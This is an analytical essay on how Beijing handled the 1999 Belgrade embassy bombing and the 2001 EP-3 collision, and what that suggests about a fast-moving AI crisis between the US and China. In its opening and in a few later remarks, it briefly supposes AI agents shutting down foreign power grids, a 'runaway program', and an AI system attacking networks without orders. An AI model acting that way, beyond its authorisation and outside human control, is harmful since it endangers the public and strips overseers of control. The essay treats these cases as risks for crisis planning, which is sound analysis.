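# How China handled crises with the United States from the 1999 embassy bombing to the 2023 balloon, and what that predicts for an AI crisis

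## Who decides in Beijing during a crisis, and what the record can show

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing has never accepted Washington's explanation that the strike was an accident. In April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island and landed on the island, where China held the crew. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States until an American fighter shot it down off the Atlantic coast. These three episodes provide much of the evidence on how China's leaders behave in a sudden crisis with the United States. It is less clear whether they help predict what Beijing would do in a crisis over artificial intelligence, because they ran for days or weeks and an AI crisis might unfold in hours.

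An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, through malfunction, loss of control, theft or misuse. Most would stay technical or commercial problems. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials that is current to August 2026, defines a crisis as a situation in which leaders perceive a threat to basic interests, feel pressure to respond in limited time, and see a raised chance of military conflict or of major political or economic damage. A fast-moving AI crisis is an AI incident that meets those conditions and forces leaders to make the important decisions within hours, probably before either government knows what happened. An example would be software agents shutting down another country's power companies when nobody can say who launched them.

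By that standard the two older cases are mild. Michael Swaine, in *Understanding the Historical Record*, the opening chapter of a 2006 volume by American and Chinese scholars, classes 1999 and 2001 as "near crises" because the interests and the time pressure were real but war was not a realistic prospect. Both cases show how Chinese leaders act when they are angry and embarrassed, but they are much weaker evidence of how those leaders would act if they expected an attack.

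### Who decides and who speaks

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, chairs the body that commands the armed forces and is head of state. If a crisis is serious enough to reach him, the Quincy Institute manual predicts that Xi would make all the key decisions himself. He would consult the Politburo Standing Committee (the small group of Party leaders that makes China's most important decisions), his personal advisers and senior officers. The manual says the need for agreement among top leaders may still slow China's replies.

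In 1999 and 2001 the top leader, Jiang Zemin, was more of a first among equals than Xi is. Swaine notes that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, Jiang at one stage had to argue against a direct confrontation with the United States. So two of the three crises happened under a more collective leadership, and only the balloon crisis happened under Xi. It isn't obvious whether this change makes a crisis easier or harder to manage, because one man can decide faster than a committee, but subordinates who fear him may tell him less.

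The Central Military Commission is the Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The reforms of 2015–16 placed it at the top of national security decision-making, under Xi's sole leadership, according to Kamphausen (2023) in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*. The removal of two generals in August 2026 left two active members on a commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the office that polices discipline in the armed forces, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports. Lower down, new generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts, according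 to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). During a purge, an acting officer probably has more reason than usual to wait for orders.

The officials whom foreigners usually meet do not make these decisions. The Foreign Ministry advises the leaders and carries their messages. In 1999 it was the most important ministry involved and coordinated the work of the others, but it did not set the policy. The defence minister has less authority than his American counterpart, who is directly below the president in the chain of command. The Chinese minister commands no troops and works largely as a diplomat, so he could not order a ship to turn round if the American defence secretary called to ask. China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026) shows the present minister, Admiral Dong Jun, doing this work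 in Britain in November 2026. Dong has no seat on the Central Military Commission.

The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, sits between the soldiers and the leaders and coordinates foreign policy across the government. The Quincy Institute manual names the head of the commission's office as the senior civilian most likely to take charge first. China also has a National Security Commission, founded in 2013, which is mainly concerned with security at home. Unlike the American National Security Council, it does not bring the agencies together to put options before the leader.

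### How a report goes up and a decision comes down

Suppose a Chinese fighter clips an American plane over the South China Sea. The manual sketches the likely route of the news:

- The unit reports to one of the PLA's five theatre commands, the regional headquarters.
- The theatre command reports to the Office of International Military Cooperation, which handles the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries.
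- That office reports to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and the head of the commission's own office probably judges whether Xi needs to know.

One well-informed Chinese contact said that Xi would probably get involved only if someone had died or a shot had been fired. Many AI incidents would involve neither in their first hours. If the contact is right, a stolen model or a runaway program could do a lot of damage before word of it reached Xi, the only person able to decide.

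The first report of an incident may be distorted, because a pilot or commander who has blundered has reason to delay or soften the bad news. Accounts differ on whether this happened after the 2001 collision. Some American observers believe that China's leaders had only the military's reports of the collision and could not check them. Chinese participants at a 2004 conference in Beijing flatly denied that the military had distorted the picture. However, Swaine also cites an American negotiator and at least one Chinese study that suggest military control of the information did play a part. The problem is probably smaller now, because the leaders reportedly have access to live video from the scene, and some urgent intelligence can skip the normal channels. Neither improvement helps as much when the incident is inside a computer network, where there is nothing to film.

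Higher up, the problem is that military and civilian intelligence move through separate channels. Swaine's chapter in *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (Scobell and Wortzel 2005) describes a military intelligence apparatus that withholds material even from some senior civilians, so the Foreign Ministry and the PLA may be working from different accounts of the same event. Bad luck has also added to the delay. In 1999 the bombs cut the embassy's link with Beijing, and in 2001 many senior leaders were in the countryside planting trees for a holiday.

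Simulations with Chinese participants suggest that leaders begin their deliberations by asking who is to blame, whether the incident could have been an accident, how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date, whether the other side is doing more than the stakes justify, and whether a third country such as Japan is acting at the same time. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders will not respond until they have agreed on the cause, the line to take and the outcome they want. Response time is the time from an incident, or from a request to talk, to the first substantive reply by someone with authority to speak for Beijing. It can be long even when the telephone works, because the leaders may still be deliberating. In an AI incident, the hardest questions to answer could be who is to blame and whether it was an accident.

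The leaders' decision can also change as others carry it out. Military plans tend to continue once approved. In 1995–96 the leaders apparently never re-examined the PLA's programme of exercises and missile firings after approving it, even as the crisis changed. Local units sometimes act in ways that conflict with national strategy. Diplomats may also stick to a script. American officials complained in 1995–96 that they kept hearing memorised talking points, and they could not tell whether their own messages were reaching China's top leaders.

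All of this assumes that the first report comes from a soldier. An accident at a Chinese AI company would more likely begin with engineers and a civilian regulator, so China's handling of SARS and COVID-19 may be a better guide than the EP-3 collision. Susan Puska's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel recounts how the authorities covered up and then under-reported SARS from November 2002 until April 2003, before a mass campaign stopped its spread. *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (Swaine 2020) describes a similar pattern in the first phase of COVID-19. Officials did not use the existing reporting system early enough, and the first expert teams in Wuhan missed how serious the outbreak was. Overall, Swaine judges that the system is bureaucratic and strongly seeks consensus, but generally works very effectively once set in motion. In a crisis that lasts hours, though, a slow start may matter more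 than how well the system works afterwards.

### Rhetoric, talking and force

Some writers call China's crisis behaviour aggressive and others call it cautious, but they are often describing different things. Beijing can be harsh in its public statements, slow to talk in private and cautious about using force in the same week.

During the Taiwan Strait crisis, Beijing's public warnings were much harsher than its private diplomacy. In March 1996 the PLA fired missiles into the sea near two Taiwanese ports ahead of the island's presidential election, and Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups. China's premier publicly warned against a show of force in the strait. Yet according to *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu 2008), a Chinese scholar's account, Beijing had announced the date and place of each exercise in advance, had privately assured Washington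 about their limits, and had a deputy foreign minister in Washington for a day of talks with the national security adviser. China responded to the carriers mainly with words, though Wu thinks it would have gone further had they entered the strait.

In that case China talked readily, but it had planned the exercises and already knew its position. In the closing chapter of the Scobell and Wortzel volume, Frank Miller and Andrew Scobell judge Beijing adept at crises it manufactures, usually capable in those it sees coming and "at sea" in those that take it by surprise. A fast-moving AI crisis would most likely be a surprise.

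The Quincy Institute manual finds that Chinese leaders have often used force only after what they regarded as a first use by the other side, as in Korea and in the border clashes with India in the 1960s. Swaine writes that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping resorted to limited force quite easily, sometimes against much stronger opponents, and that their successors have been far more careful. The first-use pattern is not fully reliable. Beijing might count it as first use if an opponent merely moved forces close and put them on high alert. And in 1969, in the view of many American scholars, Mao started a border fight with the Soviet Union, and Moscow considered a major strike in return, possibly a nuclear one.

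Kamphausen takes a darker view of the Xi years, arguing in the volume's introduction that the PLA may be growing comfortable with frequent crises and that Beijing probably sees them as chances to change the status quo. The evidence includes live-fire exercises around Taiwan, dangerous manoeuvres near American ships and planes, the suspension of several military dialogues in August 2022 and the refusal of a direct military line in June 2023. This is good evidence that China has become less willing to talk and more willing to take risks, but it doesn't include any decision to fire on American forces.

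Harsh language is sometimes a serious warning. In 1950 China warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel in Korea. American officials dismissed the warning, partly because it came through an Indian ambassador they did not trust, and China went to war.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the detail comes from participants' memoirs and interviews. The Carnegie Endowment's 2006 volume has one American and one Chinese chapter on each of two crises, the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision. Dennis Blair, who led US forces in the Pacific in 2001, co-wrote the American chapter on the collision. Participants tend to defend what they did, and pairing the chapters only partly corrects for that.

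Official and leaked Chinese accounts are the sources closest to the leaders' meetings, but outsiders can rarely authenticate the leaks. The official accounts have gaps at the crucial points because the government treats intelligence and its use as highly sensitive and does not let scholars research it. Swaine observes that almost none of the Chinese chapters in the 2006 volume mentions any specific information the leaders had at the time.

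Chinese doctrine is easier to obtain but harder to use to predict decisions. A maxim from Mao's war against Japan advises struggle "on just grounds, to our advantage, with restraint". The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi writes that Beijing has cited it as a reason to compromise with Washington, while Swaine suggests that too much faith in it encouraged the gamble of 1969. Because the maxim is consistent with both decisions, it would not have predicted either.

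Survey experiments ask ordinary Chinese citizens to judge their government's response to an invented crisis. The answers show what people will tell a researcher, which may not be what worries the leadership. The Quincy Institute manual instead rests largely on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, none of whom had a career or a country at stake in the exercises. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command funded the project, and a foundation with PLA connections led the Chinese side, so the Chinese participants may have been trying to send a message as well as play their roles.

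Logs of calls made and refused are the best source for response times, but they don't show why a call went unanswered. Most accounts of refused calls are American, because Washington usually places the call and its officials then describe the silence to reporters and in their memoirs. A Chinese account, where one exists, can explain the same event differently. Wu Baiyi writes in a chapter on 1999 that Chinese officials put off direct contact because they feared a bad conversation between the two presidents, and that the Americans mistook the delay for hostility.

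## The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on the night of 24 March 1999, over Serbian attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without taking the decision to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. Beijing objected strongly, partly because it could imagine a similar intervention over Tibet or Xinjiang. Even so, Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington in April with large concessions for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Clinton turned the offer down, and Zhu went home to severe criticism. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999) describes how the embassy bombing a month later exposed Jiang Zemin to the same criticism, with nationalist opponents accusing him of "selling out the country". So the two leaders with the most invested in good relations with Washington were already on the defensive when they had to decide how to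 respond.

### From the strike to the telephone call

Shortly before midnight on 7 May in Belgrade (5.45 a.m. on Saturday 8 May in Beijing), an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy. The bombs killed three journalists: Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and his wife Zhu Ying of the newspaper Guangming Daily. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government* reports 21 wounded.

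The time difference made the crisis worse, because Beijing's working day fell during Washington's night. The American ambassador, James Sasser, contacted the Foreign Ministry that morning to apologise for a "terrible mistake", but Washington said nothing more for most of the day. Meanwhile, China's leaders held an emergency meeting, the government issued a formal protest, and a deputy foreign minister summoned Sasser to hear it. By the afternoon, crowds were gathering outside the American embassy.

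That evening, Beijing time, CIA director George Tenet and defence secretary William Cohen gave Washington's first explanation, saying that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency and had mistaken the embassy for it. They said they "deeply regret" the casualties. Later that night Clinton told reporters that the bombing was a tragic mistake, but that the air war had to continue and that the word "barbaric" properly applied to the policies of the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright then took a letter to the Chinese embassy in Washington, in which she expressed deep regret, defended the air campaign again and, according to Wu Xinbo, accused China of siding with Milosevic.

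Wu thinks these statements made matters worse. In Chinese, an apology is more formal than regret and implies that the speaker accepts responsibility, but Clinton had offered his regrets in passing while defending the war. Some Americans agreed at the time. In a 1999 comment included in Pacific Forum (2018), an American writer called the first statement weak and mocked its "blame Milosevic" line. Swaine reports that the Chinese side also misread Albright's letter as Washington's final word, when more was on the way.

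The Chinese authorities allowed the protests and bused students to the embassy district, but the crowds soon grew beyond what they had planned for. In Beijing people threw rocks, paint and a few petrol bombs over the US embassy wall, and early on Sunday the staff began destroying sensitive documents because they thought the crowd might break in. In Chengdu protesters burned the consul general's residence, and the missions in Guangzhou and Shanghai suffered minor damage. No American in China was killed or seriously hurt, according to a State Department official's testimony to Congress on 27 May (USC US-China Institute, *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999).

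The leaders met again on Sunday afternoon, and Vice President Hu Jintao then addressed the country on television. He said the government supported all lawful protest, warned against disorder and promised to protect foreign missions and residents. Two days later, the Los Angeles Times commentary *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations* treated the choice of Hu as significant because Jiang and Zhu were the leaders most closely identified with the American relationship.

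On Monday 10 May Beijing postponed high-level military contacts and consultations on arms control, non-proliferation and international security. It also suspended the human rights dialogue. That afternoon Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands. At a White House event later that day, Clinton told the Chinese people, "I apologize, I regret this."

State media first reported the American apologies on 11 May, three days after Sasser made the first one. The demonstrations were over by 12 May, when a special plane brought the ashes of the dead to Beijing. On 13 May Jiang told a rally that China was not to be bullied and that the policy of opening to the outside world would continue. Clinton signed a book of condolence the same day.

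Clinton first tried to call Jiang on 9 May, over the presidential line opened in 1998, but the Chinese side declined to arrange the call. The two presidents did not speak until 14 May. The State Department called the delay "inexplicable" in its testimony, but it is consistent with the fear of a bad conversation that Wu Baiyi describes.

How quickly Beijing responded depends on what counts as a substantive reply. A deputy minister delivered a protest within about half a day. Beijing took about two and a half days to tell Washington what China wanted, and Jiang spoke to Clinton after six days.

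### Four demands, and what became of them

Tang's demands, as listed in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), had mixed results:

- **An open and official apology to the government, the people and the victims' families.** Washington met this one. In December 1999 the ministry's own spokesman acknowledged that American and other NATO leaders had apologised in public.
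- **A complete and thorough investigation.** Washington carried out an inquiry and sent Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, to Beijing in mid-June to present the findings. Beijing rejected them and was still asking for a thorough investigation in December.
- **Prompt disclosure of the detailed results.** The State Department published the text of Pickering's presentation on 6 July. That met the demand in form, but Beijing did not regard the results as an honest account.
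- **Severe punishment of those responsible.** In April 2000 the CIA fired one employee, whom it did not name, and disciplined six others. This was well short of what Beijing had asked for, because the punishments were for carelessness and Beijing wanted perpetrators.

China also asked the Security Council to condemn the bombing. On 14 May the Council expressed "profound regrets" and "deep sorrow". The Foreign Ministry's history of the episode describes that statement as a condemnation. This suggests that Beijing could accept softer wording than it had asked for if it was free to describe the result at home in its own terms.

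When Pickering came, the Chinese side pressed for compensation, which had not been on Tang's list. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead. On 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building if Congress provided the money, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions.

Normal contact resumed gradually over about a year and a half. Paul Godwin, in his chapter on the crisis in Scobell and Wortzel, dates the first clear signal to 12 June, when Qian Qichen, a senior leader, said that China did not want a confrontation. Jiang, Zhu and the defence minister each received Sasser at the end of that month, before he left his post. In July Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described the island's relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. This caused a new quarrel, but this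 time Clinton and Jiang talked by telephone. They met in New Zealand in September and restarted the trade talks. The two governments agreed on China's WTO entry on 15 November, and five days later Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official, was in Beijing to reopen military contacts. The regular defence talks resumed in January 2000, but the presidents did not agree to reopen the human rights dialogue until that November.

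China got the trade agreement it wanted within about six months, while the dialogue it cared about least remained suspended for a year and a half. The sequence alone doesn't show whether Beijing planned it or simply moved faster on what it valued.

### What is known of the leaders' meetings

The fullest account of the first meeting comes from *Zhu Rongji in 1999*, a leaked account published under the name Zong Hairen. Godwin relies on it. According to Zong, the Politburo, the wider body of Party leaders that includes the Standing Committee, met on the morning of 8 May and after considerable debate took five decisions:

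- to condemn the bombing, and have the American ambassador convey China's strongest protest to NATO
- to ask for a special meeting of the Security Council
- to send an aircraft to Belgrade to bring embassy staff home
- to guide the protests at American missions
- to put enough police on the streets to prevent extreme behaviour.

In this account, Jiang had to look tough on the United States without losing the trade, technology and investment that China's growth depended on.

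Four of the five decisions match what China visibly did over the next few days, and police were also on the streets, though too few. This is weaker support than it looks, because anyone writing after the event could have worked out a plausible set of decisions from the newspapers. A second Chinese account, by Wu Baiyi, gives better support. It also describes a leadership meeting on the morning of 8 May and a concern to "prevent disorder and loss of control", and it adds the meeting on 9 May that approved the suspensions and tightened control of the crowds. Wu Xinbo, however, writes that the first meeting also settled the conditions Washington would have to meet, which are missing from the list Godwin takes from Zong. If Wu Xinbo is right, the leaders had a list of demands two days before they handed it over.

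Zong is least reliable on motive. Godwin's description of Jiang's dilemma and his list of decisions both rest on the same two pages of Zong's book, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check what Jiang said or thought. The book is also about Zhu, who needed defending in 1999, so it may flatter him. The Asia Society credits Zhu with urging moderation on the grounds that stability was more important than vengeance. That is plausible, since his main project was getting China into the WTO, but it is also what his admirers would naturally say. It seems safe to believe Zong on the meeting and the broad decisions, but not to rely much on his account of who argued for what.

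### Did Beijing manage the crisis or improvise?

The two chapters on the bombing in the Carnegie Endowment volume differ on this even in their titles. Wu Baiyi's is titled "Chinese Crisis Management During the 1999 Embassy Bombing Incident". The chapter by Campbell, the Pentagon official who had gone to Beijing that November, and Richard Weitz is titled "The Chinese Embassy Bombing: Evidence of Crisis Management?"

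A fair amount of evidence supports Wu Baiyi's account. China's leaders met within hours, arranged transport for the students so that marches would not draw in laid-off workers along the way, and changed course on the second day when the crowds became dangerous. He describes even the refused telephone call as a precaution. But Campbell and Weitz report that from Monday, 10 May, the security forces let only groups with written permission protest at the embassy, and the crowds shrank within a day. The police could probably have done the same on Saturday night. The two Americans also criticize their own side, judging that White House staff probably underestimated how strongly China would react.

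Godwin considers China's conduct more calculated than either chapter does. He argues that Beijing saw that Washington wanted a quick settlement and deliberately delayed one, so that the United States had to keep asking and Jiang looked resolute. He thinks Beijing planned to stop before the delay seriously harmed the relationship. Wagener (2000), in *Die Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft in Belgrad*, also finds that the leadership treated the bombing as a political opportunity, though mistrust really did grow.

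A divided leadership would also have been slow to resolve the crisis. Godwin himself says that division at the top probably explains why Pickering, who was ready to travel in late May or early June, had to wait until mid-June, yet he counts the long resolution as strategy. Both could be true, but the dates alone cannot show how much of the delay anyone intended. American specialists also disagreed at the time. The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) records a meeting of thirteen of them on 30 June. Several attributed Beijing's refusal to accept the American explanation to real debate and frustration among the leaders. Others saw a tactic to calm public anger while keeping the useful parts of the relationship.

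The trade talks show how easy it is to read too much intent into China's actions. The State Department told Congress on 27 May that the talks had been on hold since the bombing, at China's insistence, but the announcement of 10 May had not listed them among the suspended contacts. The Los Angeles Times commentary interpreted the omission as a signal that Beijing was still open to negotiating. Beijing may have meant it as one, or it may have been too risky for anyone there to be seen negotiating with Americans that month, and the announcement simply didn't mention it.

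Beijing probably improvised for the first two days and managed the crisis more skilfully after that. On the Saturday it made quick, sensible decisions about protests and planes, but misjudged the crowds so badly that it needed a second meeting. From the Monday onwards it knew what it was asking for, controlled the streets and chose when to talk.

### Was the strike deliberate?

Pickering's account in June described three failures. The first was in locating the target, the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. An intelligence officer looked for it on two Yugoslav maps and one American one, none of which marked the directorate or showed the embassy where it now stood. The officer therefore estimated the position from the pattern of street numbers on parallel streets, and mistakenly arrived at the embassy. Soldiers use this method to get a rough location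 in the field, but it is not suitable for aiming bombs.

The second failure was that the databases that should have caught the error still placed the embassy at its former address in the old part of Belgrade. The third was that American and European commands reviewed the target's location and noticed nothing wrong. Three days after the strike, Cohen admitted an "institutional error" involving outdated maps, according to the Heritage Foundation's *No Concessions to China After the Mistaken Embassy Bombing*. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, notes that Tenet later testified that his agency had supplied the wrong coordinates.

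China disputed each part of the American explanation. It said the United States clearly knew the layout of Belgrade's foreign missions and must have known where the embassy was. It said that choosing a bombing target by a method meant for soldiers on the ground was illogical. It also said that American databases were updated often and kept targets separate from places not to hit, and that it was inconceivable that the review had missed the error.

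The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the second and third failures were largely the same. If every database had the embassy in the wrong place, a reviewer who checked the target against all of them would still find no embassy there. The point about knowledge is stronger. An Amnesty International investigation concluded that the basic information needed to prevent the mistake was widely and publicly available. *Bombs over Belgrade* (War on the Rocks, 2019), an essay by the American army officer Tom Fox, adds that this was the only target in the air campaign that the CIA selected, which is the fact that has fed the most suspicion.

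The case for a deliberate strike rests mainly on a November 1999 report in the British newspaper The Observer. It said the Americans bombed the embassy on purpose because the Serbian militia leader known as Arkan was using it to send messages to his men in Kosovo. Albright, Tenet and the British foreign secretary denied this, and Fox writes that the governments concerned all rejected it. A media watchdog that found the report credible noted that this was the only target the CIA had nominated. It also cited a claim in another British newspaper that the bombs had struck only the embassy's intelligence section, and public doubts from Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. Schröder had his own reasons for irritation, as the German survey *Übersichten* (1999) records that the bombing cut his planned three-day visit to China to one day.

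None of that evidence does much to show whether the bombing was deliberate or a mistake. For example, this was the first and only target the CIA chose, which could fit a plot but also means the agency had little practice at choosing targets. Based on what has been published, a mistake seems more likely, mainly because the official account explains in some detail how the checks failed and embarrasses the people who gave it. However, most of the records behind that account belong to the United States government, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

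### Why the belief mattered more than the truth

Few people in China took the American explanation on trust. Weggel (1999), in *NATO-Bomben zerstören die chinesische Botschaft in Belgrad*, reported two theories circulating that month, one that the attack was fully intentional and another that it was a test of China. A letter from Guizhou published by ICWA (2015), an American fellowship organisation, quotes a Chinese bomber pilot who had "no question" that the United States had meant to hit the embassy. He thought the American government, or at least a faction within it, wanted to destabilise China.

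Wu Xinbo, citing an interview with a senior PLA officer, writes that China's leaders also believed the bombing was intentional when they met on the first morning. They suspected "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services. Wu, who is generally critical of Washington's conduct in the crisis, thinks Beijing should have waited for evidence before reaching this conclusion.

Whatever had really happened at the CIA, the leaders' belief that the bombing was deliberate explains much of their behaviour. If it was an attack, angry crowds were a legitimate response. Expressions of regret for an accident would have sounded evasive, because they left out what Beijing thought needed explaining. The demand for severe punishment also makes more sense if there were culprits to find. The theory that rogue elements were responsible may also have helped contain the crisis, since it allowed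 Jiang to be furious with the United States and still do business with Clinton, who on this theory had not ordered the strike. That last point is an inference, and no published account of the meetings confirms it.

The leaders may have been less certain than they claimed, and found the belief useful. The specialists who saw a tactical exercise in June 1999 thought something like this. But Beijing has kept to its position long after it stopped being tactically useful, and Wu's criticism would make little sense if he thought the leaders had been pretending.

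The order of events on 8 May matters especially for judging how Beijing assigns blame. The leaders met in the morning, and Tenet and Cohen explained the targeting error that evening. So when the leaders formed their view of the cause, they had at most an ambassador's apology from the American side. Pickering gave a full explanation more than five weeks later, and by then accepting it would have meant telling an angry public that its government had been wrong.

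China might have rejected even a faster explanation, because it would still have come from the accused party and relied on records that China could not inspect. Chinese leaders would also have had to believe that the most technically advanced armed forces in the world had used bad maps. Godwin accepts that the bombing was a mistake but asks who could have believed it, and recalls that in 1988 an American cruiser with a highly advanced air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner in error. An American government would probably face the same difficulty if it tried to explain that an AI system had attacked Chinese networks without orders, because people are less likely to believe in an accident when they think the developer is highly capable.

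The crisis ended without agreement on the cause of the bombing. The United States apologised in the form China had asked for, paid compensation and waited. China resumed the contacts it valued but continued to reject the American explanation. The two sides took months to reach this arrangement, and could do so because neither had to decide in the first few hours whether a second strike was coming.

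## The 2001 collision near Hainan

By the time George W. Bush became president in January 2001, relations had largely recovered from the embassy bombing. Bush had called China a strategic competitor during his campaign, but Vice Premier Qian Qichen had a friendly visit to Washington in March, and Bush planned to travel to China in October. Beijing also wanted to join the WTO and host the 2008 Olympics. Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who was then the American ambassador, thinks both hopes made China's reaction to the collision milder, according to The Wire China (2026), which collected participants' memories for the 25th anniversary.

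But the two militaries were getting closer to an accident off China's southern coast. A Chinese officer complained that American reconnaissance flights had increased from about 200 a year in the late 1990s to four or five a week in late 2000, according to Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel. By those figures, the increase was at most about 30 per cent. China had already brought up the flights in mid-2000 at a meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), a 1998 agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. The senior American officer there replied that the United States would not change what it was doing.

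Chinese fighters then began to fly closer. On Christmas Day one came within 30 feet of an American plane. Washington protested to the Foreign Ministry, whose officials seemed to know little about what the pilots were doing. A few weeks before the collision, Admiral Blair had the embassy's defence attaché warn the PLA that somebody was going to get hurt. Blair told The Wire China that he never found out whether the officers who received the warning passed it on.

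### The collision

On the morning of Sunday 1 April, two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted the EP-3, a slow propeller-driven plane with 24 people aboard, about 70 miles from Hainan. According to Godwin's summary of the US Navy's reconstruction, the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot when Lieutenant Commander Wang Wei brought his fighter within ten feet of its left side and saluted. On a second pass he came within five feet and gestured at the crew. On the third he approached too fast, raised the fighter's nose to lose speed and hit the EP-3's outer left propeller, which tore his aircraft apart. An American crew member saw a parachute, but a two-week search by Chinese ships and aircraft failed to find Wang.

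The EP-3 rolled over and fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. Twenty-six minutes after the collision, he landed at Lingshui, the naval air base on Hainan from which Wang had taken off. Osborn had sent 10 to 15 distress calls and heard no answer. Godwin suggests that the tower may have been on a different frequency, or that the crew could not hear a reply over the air rushing through the damaged plane.

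Osborn also told The Wire China that the second Chinese pilot asked for permission to shoot the EP-3 down and that his controllers refused. He does not explain how he knows this. If he is right, someone on the Chinese side made the right decision in a dangerous situation within minutes, almost certainly without asking Beijing.

### Twelve hours to a meeting, sixty to see the crew

The embassy began calling the Foreign Ministry on Sunday morning but could not get through. Many of the leaders were out of town. Darryl Johnson, who worked on the crisis at the State Department in Washington, told ADST that the ministry apparently had nothing like his department's 24-hour operations centre. Six hours after the collision, the US Pacific Command published a short account on its website and asked for the return of the plane and crew. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the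 United States*, Foreign Minister Tang (2009) complains that it did not mention the missing Chinese pilot.

Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong received Prueher about twelve hours after the collision, or ten by Johnson's memory. Zhou said that the American plane had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed the fighter and landed without permission, and he demanded an apology and reparations. The government gave the public its version the same night. As in 1999, Beijing's first reply took about half a day and was a protest.

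The Americans waited much longer to see the crew. The Foreign Ministry told them that they could meet the crew on the second day, but the Chinese officer in charge on Hainan would not allow it. The defence attaché, Brigadier General Neal Sealock, finally got in to see the crew at around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after the landing. Johnson concluded that a promise from the Foreign Ministry did not necessarily bind the military. Ted Gong, a consular officer on Sealock's team, recalls in the second part of The Wire China's oral history (2026) that the officials across the table said they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what Beijing was doing.

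Meanwhile, the two presidents argued in public. On 2 April Bush said he was troubled by China's slow response, and the next day he said it was time for the crew to come home. Jiang Zemin told a foreign visitor on 3 April that the United States must apologise and stop all reconnaissance flights along China's coast. On 4 April Jiang left for a planned tour of Latin America. Before leaving, according to Tang, he put Hu Jintao in charge of the incident and told Tang to take personal responsibility for the diplomacy.

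American officials disagree about what Jiang's absence meant. Johnson remembers that the process virtually stopped until Jiang came back on about 9 April. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, a report for the US Congress by Kan, Best and colleagues (2001), gives Jiang's scheduled return as 17 April, five days after the crew went home, so Johnson has probably misremembered. Dennis Wilder, who then ran the CIA's analysis of China, took the trip as a sign that Jiang did not want a crisis. The dates fit Wilder's view better, since Tang counts eleven rounds of talks in Beijing between 5 and 10 April, while Jiang was abroad. However, Jiang had set the main demands before he left and could presumably still be reached.

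### Six drafts

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, seems to have seen early on that some expression of regret would be necessary. Digital Journal's *White House Called Friends Of Bush Sr. For Advice* carried a Newsweek report that he proposed one to the national security adviser on 3 April and got nowhere. By the next day he was expressing regret in public, and that evening he sent Qian a letter proposing a way out. Prueher and Zhou turned it into five steps:

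1. China would publish Powell's regret over the pilot.
2. The United States would make an official statement of condolence, with regret for entering Chinese airspace.
3. China would release the crew.
4. The two sides would meet to discuss how to avoid further accidents.
5. They would arrange the return of the plane.

One of the eight principles of crisis management that Swaine lists is to break a large dispute into smaller ones. The five steps split the dispute this way, so China could release the crew before the two governments had to agree on the plane or the reconnaissance flights.

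The official statement became a letter from Prueher to Tang. China wanted it to apologise in plain English for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the landing. It also wanted an admission that the plane had entered without permission, and thanks for China's treatment of the crew. Tang describes six drafts:

| Draft | Date | What was new | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 April, evening | "Concern" for the pilot | No |
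| 2 | 6 April, morning | Regret to Wang's family and comrades, with a statement that Washington could not apologise for an accident | No |
| 3 | 6 April, evening | Stronger wording, which the Americans said Bush had approved as final | Better, but still no |
| 4 | 7 April, noon | More concessions, but a request to remove the plane by 7 May | No, and no conditions |
| 5 | 8 April, evening | "Very sorry", the words about permission, thanks, and no date for the plane | Basically yes |
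| 6 | Soon after | Small American changes | Yes |

Tang wrote this account for a Party journal and presents the talks as a steady American retreat under Chinese pressure. American accounts confirm that the two sides fought over every line of the letter. But China did not win all the demands Tang lists, because the final letter did not apologise for the collision.

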